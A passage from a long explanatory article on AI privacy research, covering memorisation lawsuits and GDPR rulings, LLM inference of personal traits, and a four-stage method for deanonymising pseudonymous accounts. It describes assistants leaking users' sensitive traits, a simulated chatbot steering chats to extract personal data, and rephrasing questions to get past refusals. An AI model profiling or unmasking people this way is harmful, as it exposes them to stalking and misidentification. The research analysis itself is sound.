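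The same correction applies to attribute inference, where it makes the neglect look worse. Before 2024, most research in that category studied what someone could deduce from a neural network's internal representation of a text, a list of numbers that few people see. Only the later work resembles saltmarsh's case, in which anyone can paste ordinary posts into a chatbot and ask a question. The later work's share must be well below 5.8%.

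The choice of conferences, by contrast, probably lowered the neglected topics' share of the count, though by an unknown amount. The count leaves out specialist privacy venues, such as the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, and those in human-computer interaction, the field that studies what people understand about the software they use. Researchers who study consent or people's expectations often publish at these venues. Mireshghallah and Li were still writing in September 2025, before some of that year's conferences had met, so the count probably under-represents the newest work.

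No later count on this scale seems to exist, so the evidence of a change since then is indirect. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) surveys privacy in agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools and act for a user. It covers work from 2023 to 2026 and excludes memorisation in standalone models, except where it affects the data an agent handles. The field has grown enough to need its own survey, but the survey names only two other works that share its premise that privacy depends on everything an agent does, not just on its final output.

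Papers on agents could have multiplied without overtaking work on memorisation or reducing its share of privacy research, because both topics can grow at once. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah describes the number of AI privacy papers as growing exponentially, and faster since ChatGPT. Work on memorisation was also plentiful in 2026, when researchers extracted books from commercial chatbots and OpenAI tested canaries in fine-tuned models.

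### Why researchers chose memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li attribute the imbalance to the large communities that had formed around certain technologies. Most of the technologies they list, such as federated learning and encrypted computation, explain the second row of the table, while differential privacy explains the first. This is their interpretation of the field, and they did not survey researchers about how they choose topics.

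The papers' authorship gives their explanation some support. Carlini led the canary experiments of 2018, the extraction from GPT-2 in 2020 and the likelihood-ratio attack of 2021, and helped lead the ChatGPT study of 2023. Differential privacy had a precise definition from 2006, and Shokri and colleagues had set out the membership question by 2016. When large language models arrived, an experienced group of researchers already had questions to ask about them and ways to score the answers.

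The other explanations are inferences from how the work is done. One is that memorisation is easy to check, because a program can compare a model's output with the training text. *Hubble*, the set of models built to study memorisation, has biographies planted in its training data, so researchers know exactly which personal facts a model has seen. The data also includes planted chats, in which speakers with random usernames talk in the character of an assigned persona. Researchers can use these to test whether a model connects a username with traits that appear only indirectly. They can therefore check inference in a similar way, but they had to use made-up characters to do so.

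Access to data is probably another reason the research focuses on memorisation. Anyone can download GPT-Neo or OLMo together with the text it was trained on, so a university group can measure memorisation in these models without a company's permission. To find out how often users try to profile their neighbours, the same group would need a representative set of chatbot conversations, which nobody outside the chatbot companies can download. Mireshghallah and Li note that people often hide their use of AI, which makes any outside record of misuse incomplete and biased.

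Researchers also had a formal defence against memorisation. A researcher who finds that a model memorises canaries can retrain it with DP-SGD and report how the exposure changes at each value of ε. No such number exists for saltmarsh. Mireshghallah and Li write that current technical approaches offer "little traction" on the harms they consider most pressing. Researchers who want a publishable result may prefer a problem that already has a partial solution, but no one has tested how much this affects their choices.

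### Do the weights contain a copy?

Lawsuits have given people outside privacy research a reason to care about memorisation. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper explain that courts in copyright cases had concentrated on how companies trained their models and what the models produced. Until November 2025, judges paid little attention to whether a model was itself a copy of the works it was trained on.

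That month, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. According to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the models behind ChatGPT contained the disputed lyrics in reproducible form. It held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. It made no difference that the models stored the lyrics as probability values, because someone could retrieve them. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this covers copies made for analysis, not a copy in the finished model.

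The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine lyrics in its output and in the model (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Each breach could cost OpenAI up to €250,000. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still open in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described GEMA's next victory.

That case, decided by the same court in July 2026, concerned Suno, a company whose software generates music. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model. The judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original and still count as copies. The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, reports in *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that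 the judges had also heard about academic work on extraction.

A British court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper think the most likely result under current law is a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract. They find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these lawsuits, including Meta and Anthropic.

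Under a functional test, extraction measurements would count as evidence. In Cooper and colleagues' example of *The Da Vinci Code*, the 12.3% of the book that someone could realistically extract would carry far more weight than the 68.5% that the model had memorised.

These cases do little for Marta Lindqvist directly. Copyright protects the wording of a work, but Marta needs protection for a fact, however it is worded. A lawsuit over lyrics can still lead to better ways to measure what is in a model, which privacy researchers can then use.

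### Do the weights contain personal data?

A similar question about people arises in European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain Marta's number in this legal sense, she might be able to demand that the company erase it from the model. Otherwise, she can only make demands about what the chatbot receives and outputs.

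*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that a language model stores no personal data. It gives the example of the name "Mia Müller", which a model processes as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority argues that no fragment identifies anyone, and that the weights record only how fragments tend to follow one another. It also concludes that a company may use a model even if the developer broke the law in training it.

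This argument would wrongly imply that a telephone directory stored on a computer contains no personal data, since the computer also stores it as numbers that mean nothing individually. The claim that weights hold only general patterns also conflicts with the canary experiments, in which models memorised a particular random number.

HmbBfDI has a better argument about effort. Under European case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI's discussion paper points out that the $200 spent on the ChatGPT attack covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the nine terabytes of text they used to check the output, and that getting around a model's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. This describes the risk fairly for most people, since a name alone rarely retrieves a phone number. But a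 stranger who wants to reach one person needs less effort to check the output, because they can ring the number.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, answered the question differently in December 2024, at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* accepts that a model can absorb personal data into its weights even if nobody designed it to, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may treat it as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data was used in training. A model that anyone can download may need to resist stronger attacks than one that only a company's employees can use.

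If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. If the model has retained personal data, the unlawful training can make later use unlawful too. Developers therefore have a strong reason to measure extraction and report low rates.

The methods regulators would use come from the research literature. In a presentation on how to test a claim of anonymity, the EDPB (2025) listed membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation and attempts to reconstruct the training data. The board's opinion cites Shokri, Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues, and the board expects further work on extraction to help regulators judge the remaining risk.

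The opinion also cites Staab and colleagues' study of inference from ordinary text, but the test for anonymity covers only people in the training data. A model could pass the test and still name saltmarsh's city. The GDPR may separately apply to what a company does with posts that a user pastes into its chatbot, but measuring what the weights contain does not help determine whether it applies.

The legal argument has continued. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the Danish authority had also said that models contain no personal data, and argues that memorised data could bring the model itself under the GDPR. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority explicitly gave up its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, still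 argues that comparing models with databases misleads lawmakers about how privacy risks arise. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *German AI consultation open to Irish submissions* (2025), the EDPB's opinion prompted Germany's federal authority to hold a public consultation on memorisation in 2025.

The canary experiments and the extraction from GPT-2 came years before the Hamburg paper, the EDPB's opinion and the first Munich judgment, so these legal developments can't explain how the research focus began. At first, research mostly influenced the law, since regulators cited the experiments as a reason to take up the question. The law is more likely to explain why the work continues. Regulators, music publishers and developers now need to know what a model has memorised, and none of them needs to measure attribute inference to settle these disputes.

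### Does the focus match the harm?

Mireshghallah and Li call the 48.4% share "a significant misallocation of research effort" compared with real threats, which they illustrate with incidents. In January 2025, security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok became searchable online after users pressed a share button. In April 2025, people found that ChatGPT could often work out where an ordinary photograph had been taken, and users of the Chinese platform Weibo discovered that its AI search could reveal personal details about an account's owner. When Mireshghallah and Li discuss training-data leakage, they cite experiments but describe no comparable incident.

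Their examples show that other kinds of exposure happen outside the laboratory. However, the researchers chose them to illustrate an argument and did not collect them systematically, so they cannot be used to compare how often each kind of incident occurs or how much harm it does. Any list of reported incidents will also understate leaks through memorisation or attribute inference, because these are hard to trace, whereas security researchers can find an open database and name its owner.

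A category's share of papers is also a poor measure of how well people are protected. The DeepSeek and Grok cases belong to the second row of the table, which has 43.6% of the papers and so appears well studied. But more papers would probably have done little in either case. Computing on encrypted data could in principle have kept the DeepSeek logs unreadable, but so could ordinary access control on the database, and the Grok users needed a clearer button.

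One argument for the focus on memorisation is the nature of the problem. How models store text is a scientific question that takes hundreds of papers to answer, whereas some other serious problems need regulation or careful engineering. Low leakage rates may also be partly a result of this research, since developers now remove duplicates from training data and test their models for extraction. If so, the low rates are weak evidence that the effort was wasted.

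Responsibility is another argument for focusing on memorisation. A company copied Marta's number into a training set without asking her, and only the company can remove it from the data or retrain the model. In saltmarsh's case, another person chooses to do the harm and can try another chatbot if one declines to help. Researchers who want to prevent harm could reasonably start with the leak that has one clear cause and one party able to fix it.

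Timing accounts for some of the remaining gap. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can search the web and collect scattered facts about a person, came out only in 2025. Three papers on aggregation in ten years is less extreme neglect than it sounds, because for most of those years few people could have automated the task this way.

Developers decide what an assistant remembers, which documents it can open and where it can send information, so they are as responsible for leaks from context as for memorised text. Responsibility therefore does not explain why leakage from context makes up only 2.0% of the research. Novelty does not explain why attribute inference is neglected either. In 2020, security researchers were already studying how to deduce sensitive traits from a network's representation of a text, and by 2023 Staab and colleagues had shown that an ordinary language model could deduce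 them from the text itself.

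## Inferring personal traits from what people write

Anyone with a chatbot and somebody else's posts can try attribute inference, but only 5.8% of the papers in Mireshghallah and Li's count are about it. In the invented case of saltmarsh, the chatbot inferred which city the writer lived in. It could also infer the writer's age and job from a couple more posts.

### From clues to a guess

Suppose saltmarsh writes in January 2026: "The Seville oranges are going soft, but I can't start the marmalade until I've marked my prelims. It's the recipe I brought home in first year at high school, the week Dolly the sheep was on the news." The forum member adds this post to the earlier ones and asks the chatbot for saltmarsh's age and occupation.

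1. The software puts the posts, their dates and the question into the model's context. The prompt that Staab and colleagues used called the task a guessing game. It asked the model to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses for each trait.
2. The model links a clue to general knowledge in its weights. The news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, broke in February 1997, and pupils in the first year of a Scottish high school are about 12, so the writer was probably born in 1984 or early 1985.
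3. Some clues help to interpret others. "Prelims" are first-year exams at Oxford, but they are also practice exams that Scottish schools hold in winter. The haar and the one o'clock gun make the Scottish meaning much more likely, and the people who mark those exams are teachers.
4. The model writes out its guesses with reasons. It might put "secondary-school teacher, aged about 41" first and keep "university lecturer" as a second choice.

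Numbers can be clues too. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a price of 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea, helps place the writer in Qatar.

None of the defences against memorisation would prevent this, because the chatbot can infer these traits even if saltmarsh's posts were never in the training data. In that case, scrubbing and deduplication have nothing about saltmarsh to remove. An output filter checks for long strings copied from the training text, and "teacher, about 41" isn't one. Unlearning would have to remove the general knowledge behind the inference, such as facts about Dolly the sheep. Differential privacy limits the effect of each training record, so its guarantee can hold in full while the chatbot still infers the traits of someone who has no records in the training data.

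### The Reddit study

In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested nine models on public comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something personal, such as forums for particular cities.

The researchers had no record of these users' real ages or incomes, so they read the profiles and labelled any of eight traits they could work out. For each label, they rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the trait was to determine. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments and their dates. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

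GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). The table gives its top-1 accuracy for each trait.

| Trait | Labels | Form of the answer | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 2 options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | Free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 4 options | 91.5% |
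| Current location | 232 | Free text | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | Within five years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | Free text | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 6 options | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 5 options | 62.5% |

The averages somewhat overstate the model's performance. About a quarter of the labels concern sex, and without them the top-1 accuracy is about 81%. Top-3 accuracy means little for traits with few options. For example, two guesses are always enough for sex. Some labels also needed hardly any inference. The researchers gave the lowest difficulty rating to 311 of their original 1,184 labels, including cases like a student who mentions having finished a master's degree.

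A more serious limit is that the labels are themselves inferences, mostly from the same posts. As a check, the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain about. Careful readers evidently draw the same conclusions, but those conclusions could still be false. If saltmarsh had invented the marking as an excuse, two labellers and GPT-4 could all have answered "teacher", and the researchers would have counted GPT-4's answer as correct.

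The labels also cover only 28% of the possible combinations of person and trait, so GPT-4's accuracy applies to traits that a human reader could work out from the posts. An attacker who asks for all eight traits will also get guesses about the rest, and nobody knows how many of those are right.

GPT-4's training data might also have included the comments, along with other text about the same users. Staab and colleagues ran a version of the standard extraction test on most of the models, using 720 long comments. The close matches were text that appears all over the web, such as famous jokes and the addresses of well-known sites. This is reasonable evidence that Llama 2, which they tested as a base model, had not memorised the comments. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, because chatbots often fail to reproduce memorised text in such tests, as ChatGPT did.

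### Tests with better labels and newer models

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on 208 Reddit users who had given their own age and sex in their flair, a short tag beside a username. They first removed comments that software had flagged as stating either trait directly, and GPT-4o was still right 92.1% of the time. Flair can be false or out of date, and the comments may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The study is still better evidence than the original where labels are concerned, because these came from the users. It covers only age and sex, not traits such as income or place of birth.

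Most other tests use SynthPAI, a collection of comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. The traits are certain because the researchers chose them, but real people may leave fewer clues. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in Khan and colleagues' test but 70.6% in Yan, Liang and colleagues' *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), where the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.5%. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted the right country when the label named a city, which probably explains part of the difference between GPT-4o's scores. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), four models inferred people's occupations from 50 tweets per person, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when they had to choose between narrower categories.

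The reasons a model gives for a guess may not be what produced it. To find out which posts matter, Khan and colleagues built a system that links each guess to particular posts, typically about 3% of a user's history. They then deleted those posts for 30 of the Reddit users whose traits the system had inferred correctly, and ran it again. The system was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of posts at random. The linked posts evidently matter, but a long history usually contains other clues that can replace them.

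Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that chatted pleasantly while steering the conversation towards the user's location, age and sex. Over 224 conversations, it guessed 59.2% of these correctly. For sex alone it scored 67.9%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the result shows that such a chatbot is feasible, but not how often it would succeed with real people.

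### Photographs and voices

A photograph can contain the same kind of clue as a post, such as a road sign, a type of tree or the shape of a plug socket. Deleting the location data that a phone saves with the picture does not remove these clues. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites security research in which models inferred sensitive traits from users' images as well as their text. In April 2025, people used ChatGPT to work out where ordinary photographs had been taken. Their results give some idea of what the model can do but not how often it is wrong, since people are more likely to share a startling success than a failure.

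Models can also infer traits from the sound of a person's voice rather than from what they say. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that accept audio on 22,064 real recordings, mainly from public lectures. They took most trait labels from official biographies and public records and excluded any that someone had deduced. The nine open models identified the speaker's gender 92.9% of the time on average, but their averages for the other seven traits ranged from 14.5% for education to 42.9% for health.

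Some individual scores were much higher, but they are hard to interpret. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the best result for income, at 61.2%, yet it scored only 8.0% for social class. A model that could infer income from audio would probably do better on class.

As a control, Wang, Lin and colleagues gave models only a transcript of each recording, and accuracy dropped well below random guessing. They conclude that the information must come from the voice. But blind guessing should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that many replies contained no usable guess, and the words may still have held some clues. The evidence that models can use the voice to infer gender is still strong.

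### Clues that an assistant adds

The clues discussed so far come from the person whose traits are inferred, but an assistant that writes messages for its user can add clues of its own. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with diabetes whose assistant books a hotel for a work trip. The assistant asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the colleague who arranges the travel can easily guess.

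To measure this, the researchers invented ten users and gave the assistant a memory of each one's background and everyday activities. They added three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine request, such as one about a flight or a company dinner. A separate model tried to infer the sender's private traits from the reply alone.

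The test has two important controls. The researchers scored only requests that the assistant could fulfil without using the sensitive records. They also repeated every case with those records removed, because the guesser might name a trait by luck or because of something else in the user's background. The result is

inferential leakage = share of cases in which the guesser names the trait − the same share without the sensitive records.

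The table gives the results when the guesser had one guess per reply. "Direct" means the reply used a word for the trait, such as "diabetic". The last two columns are for assistants that were also told not to overshare.

| Model | Direct | Inferential | Direct, told not to overshare | Inferential, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
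| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The instruction nearly eliminated direct disclosure in most models but left much of the inferential leakage. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked 24.8% at low reasoning effort and 23.9% at high effort. Removing the name of the trait from the records made almost no difference, because a list of insulin supplies is enough to lead the assistant to request a refrigerator.

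In these figures, a case counts as a leak if any one of five replies gives the trait away, so a single reply would leak less often. The researchers also detected direct disclosure with a list of words, so a reply that mentions Torah study or carrying insulin on board counts only as indirect, although most readers would say that it discloses the trait. Part of the gap between the two measures therefore comes from the word list. The controls still show that assistants pass on sensitive information that the task doesn't need.

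Huang, Fu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why, or check with the user before sending a revealing reply. A recipient may still learn more from several replies than from one. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built an attack that sends an assistant several ordinary requests and compares its choices. If the assistant favours vegetarian food both when choosing a restaurant and when ordering catering, its user is probably vegetarian. Assistants can also disclose stored facts directly, which is a separate problem.

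### Rewriting a text to hide a trait

Saltmarsh could try to remove the clues before posting, but standard anonymising software helps only a little because it looks for things like names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues ran a Microsoft tool over the Reddit comments and masked every location it detected, but GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the five traits the tool could handle, accuracy on the easiest labels dropped from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest labels it dropped from 69.2% to 61.5%, a difference of one answer out of 13.

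People aren't good at spotting the clues either. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments from SynthPAI and asked which traits a model could infer. Participants recognised the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Their rewrites worked in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's.

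One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. When ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented this by changing the description to a local ghost story about an executed man. Paraphrasing was the most common approach but the least effective, because it usually changes the wording and keeps the clue. Making details vaguer or more general worked better.

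Automated rewriting works better when one model tries to infer the trait and another edits the text in response, over several rounds. In Yan and colleagues' tests on SynthPAI, an earlier method of this kind reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 41.9%. Their method, which also identifies the words that most influence an attacking model, reduced it to 33.9%. No rewriting could reduce accuracy to zero, because an attacker who guesses a trait with only a few possible values will sometimes be right.

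Yan and colleagues' rewrites seem to lose little meaning on average. A language model scored them at up to 86.7% on meaning, readability and invented content. But even when the average is high, a rewrite can lose the one detail that mattered to the writer. Removing the sauce from saltmarsh's post about the chip shop stops it from pointing to Edinburgh, but also leaves a cookery forum with nothing to discuss.

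Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text unchanged and appending a string of tokens that makes a model refuse to answer. This cut the accuracy of several open models to below 7%. Finding the string requires access to a model's probabilities, though the same string can also work on some related models. An attacker who notices the odd ending can delete it.

### Why refusals help little

Developers could instead train models to decline such questions, but in 2023 they mostly had not. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused none of their requests and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%, often apparently because a comment mentioned a topic such as domestic violence. Developers can raise these rates. In the HearSay tests, GPT-4o's audio version refused every question about a speaker's weight and 94% of those about income.

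But the same question has many innocent uses. A historian may want to know where the writer of an unsigned letter lived. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes inference as central to personalisation, since an assistant has to draw conclusions about its user to give suitable advice. Saltmarsh might paste in the same posts and ask what they reveal, which would be a sensible precaution. The chatbot usually can't tell whether the person asking wrote the posts.

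A refusal is also easy to get around. The forum member can ask where chip shops offer "salt and sauce", which is a question about food, and combine the answer with others. Someone with many targets can use an open model that doesn't refuse. Yan and colleagues add that developers cannot remove the underlying reasoning ability without making the model less useful for everything else.

### Skilled people could always do this

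One objection to this concern is that detectives, journalists and stalkers have long inferred personal traits from what people write, and earlier software could do some of it too. In a 2018 competition, the best program identified the sex of Twitter users from 100 tweets each with 82.2% accuracy, after training on 3,000 labelled authors. Staab and colleagues got 90.2% from GPT-4 on a similar sample without such training. The sample came from a published data set that may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

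They reply to the objection by arguing that the work now takes far less money and time. Two people spent a week, 112 hours in total, labelling the 520 Reddit profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 did the job in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed comparison favours GPT-4 because eight copies of the program ran at once, and one copy would have been only about 30 times faster. The labellers also did extra work, such as rating difficulty. But running more copies is much easier than hiring and training more investigators.

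At these prices, profiling a million people would cost about $38,000 with GPT-4 and $4.3 million with human readers. Newer systems can also find the text themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and affiliation and searches the web for more information about them. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, each in under 10 minutes and for less than $3. Identifying the person behind a pseudonym like saltmarsh is a further step.

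The reply is convincing for anyone who wants to profile many people, such as a scammer choosing victims. It matters less for the forum member, who has one target and could have read the posts without a chatbot. The chatbot still supplies knowledge the forum member may lack, such as what a haar is or when Scottish schools hold their prelims.

Cheap profiling also produces many errors. If GPT-4's 78.3% accuracy on age held for a million people, the model would get the ages of more than 200,000 of them wrong, and most of those people would never find out.

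## Identifying people behind pseudonymous accounts

The chatbot has guessed that saltmarsh is a secondary-school teacher in Edinburgh, aged about 41. Suppose the city has 2,000 secondary-school teachers and one in 40 is the right age, which leaves 50. If the posts also suggest that saltmarsh is a woman, about 25 remain. If they mention keeping bees, which one teacher in 50 does, the expected number drops to 0.5, so saltmarsh may well be the only person who fits. The forum member then needs a public page that links these facts to a name, such as a beekeeping club's newsletter that thanks a local teacher by name.

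*Deanonymisation* is finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or text. It can do more harm than guessing a single trait, because it links everything the account has posted to a named person.

### Matching records in tables

Researchers knew long before language models that a few ordinary facts can identify someone. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, matched medical records without names to a public voter list by postcode, birth date and sex. The list covered 5 postcodes, 2 sexes and about 36,500 possible birth dates, which makes about 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If voters were spread evenly across the combinations, each would have about an 86% chance of being the only voter with theirs. The digital-rights group EFF recounts that Sweeney identified William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from these three facts.

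Sweeney estimated that the combination of postcode, sex and date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63% from the 2000 census. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, replacing the postcode with the town lowers Sweeney's figure to 53%, and using the county lowers it to 18%.

A person's tastes can identify them, as demographic details can. Netflix had published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a data-mining contest. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that someone who roughly knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could usually find that person's record, or at least a short list that included it, because most records resembled no other record in the data. By comparing the Netflix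 records with public reviews on IMDb, the researchers found the records of some known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

Both attacks needed structured data, meaning tables in which each column holds one kind of fact. A program can check whether two birth dates match or two ratings are close. It can't do that with a post about a ruined barbecue until someone has read it and worked out that it suggests the writer lives in Edinburgh. Skilled investigators could do this for one target, but the amount of work involved protected nearly everyone else.

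Language models can now do the reading and replace the specialised matching programs. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with agents that had only a general description of the task. Given two imprecise ratings and a pool of 1,000 subscribers, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method. The researchers also selected 40 search histories rich in personal clues from a set that AOL released in 2006. In 10 cases, an agent with web access proposed an identity that the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

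### A four-stage attack on ordinary posts

The most detailed test on free text is by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. The group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the extraction of training text from GPT-2. Their method has four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises whatever could help to identify them, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby.
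2. Search: another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A program finds the candidates with the closest embeddings, which is quick even for many thousands of accounts.
3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the person and picks the most likely one. In some tests it can also pick none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
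4. Calibrate: each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold.

To score the attack, the researchers had to know who was behind each account, but they did not want to unmask anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. They therefore used accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to the user's LinkedIn page. They had a language model remove names, usernames, personal web addresses and similar direct identifiers from these accounts, but left in employers, cities and hobbies. For other tests, they split one Reddit user's history into two profiles and checked whether the attack could match them.

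### Right answers, wrong answers and no answer

In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues skipped the separate stages and gave an agent a cleaned summary of each of 338 Hacker News users. The agent searched the open web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (The published counts leave one user out.) Two measures describe the result:

precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%

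recall = correct names / all people it could have found = 226 / 338 = 67%

Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Recall indicates the danger to people with pseudonymous accounts. Wrong answers, which lower precision, endanger everyone else, because each of the 25 pointed to someone who had not written the posts.

An attacker using the four-stage method can find more people by accepting more wrong answers. In the main test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, as a stalker or employer might do if they knew a person's name and wanted to find their pseudonymous account. At a threshold that gave 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the people, or about 445, with four or five wrong answers. Accepting 90% precision raised the number found to about 535 and the wrong answers to about 59.

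The table compares the method with an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

| Task | Size of the pool | Netflix-style attack, recall at 99% precision | Four stages, recall at 99% precision | Four stages, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit user across film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit user before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

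On LinkedIn, the search stage alone reached only 4.4% recall at 99% precision, so most of the gain came from later stages. The 45.1% figure is approximate because it depends on a handful of wrong answers. In an analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% at the same precision and pool size.

The film result is so low because the researchers reduced each profile to film reviews, and nearly half of the users had only one film in common between the two halves of their history. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3.1% of these users, compared with 48.1% of users with ten or more films in common. A person's risk therefore depends heavily on how much they have written.

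### Guarded users and accounts without a match

All three tests probably overstate how many people an attacker would identify in practice. Someone who links to LinkedIn evidently isn't trying to hide, so even with the link removed, their posts may mention an employer or a conference talk that a guarded user would leave out. The two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

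Lermen and colleagues accept this about recall, but argue that wrong answers should be no more common among ordinary profiles than among their test profiles. Even if they are right, precision can fall a long way, because it also depends on how many accounts have a match in the pool. In the tests above, all of them did. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of accounts with a match, R is the recall, W is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name at all.

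Suppose an attack correctly identifies 45% of the accounts that have a match (R), links 0.45% of them to the wrong person (W), and links 0.5% of the accounts without a match to someone (F). If every account has a match, precision is 99%. It drops to 90% if one account in ten has a match, 47% if one in a hundred does, and 8% if one in a thousand does. Precision is lower still for guarded users, because the attack identifies fewer of them. If one account in ten has a match, lowering R from 45% to 4.5% reduces precision from 90% to 48%, even though the attack makes wrong guesses just as often.

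An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their method would still find about 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to support this claim. For 90% precision, the attack could wrongly name someone for at most about one in a million unmatchable accounts, and the researchers tested only 5,000. They must have seen no wrong answers among those at that threshold, but the true rate could still be up to about 6 in 10,000, which would reduce precision to 1.5%. A stalker with one target could check a few candidates by hand, but a government or company that acted automatically on such matches could accuse many more innocent people than guilty ones.

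### Did the models already know these people?

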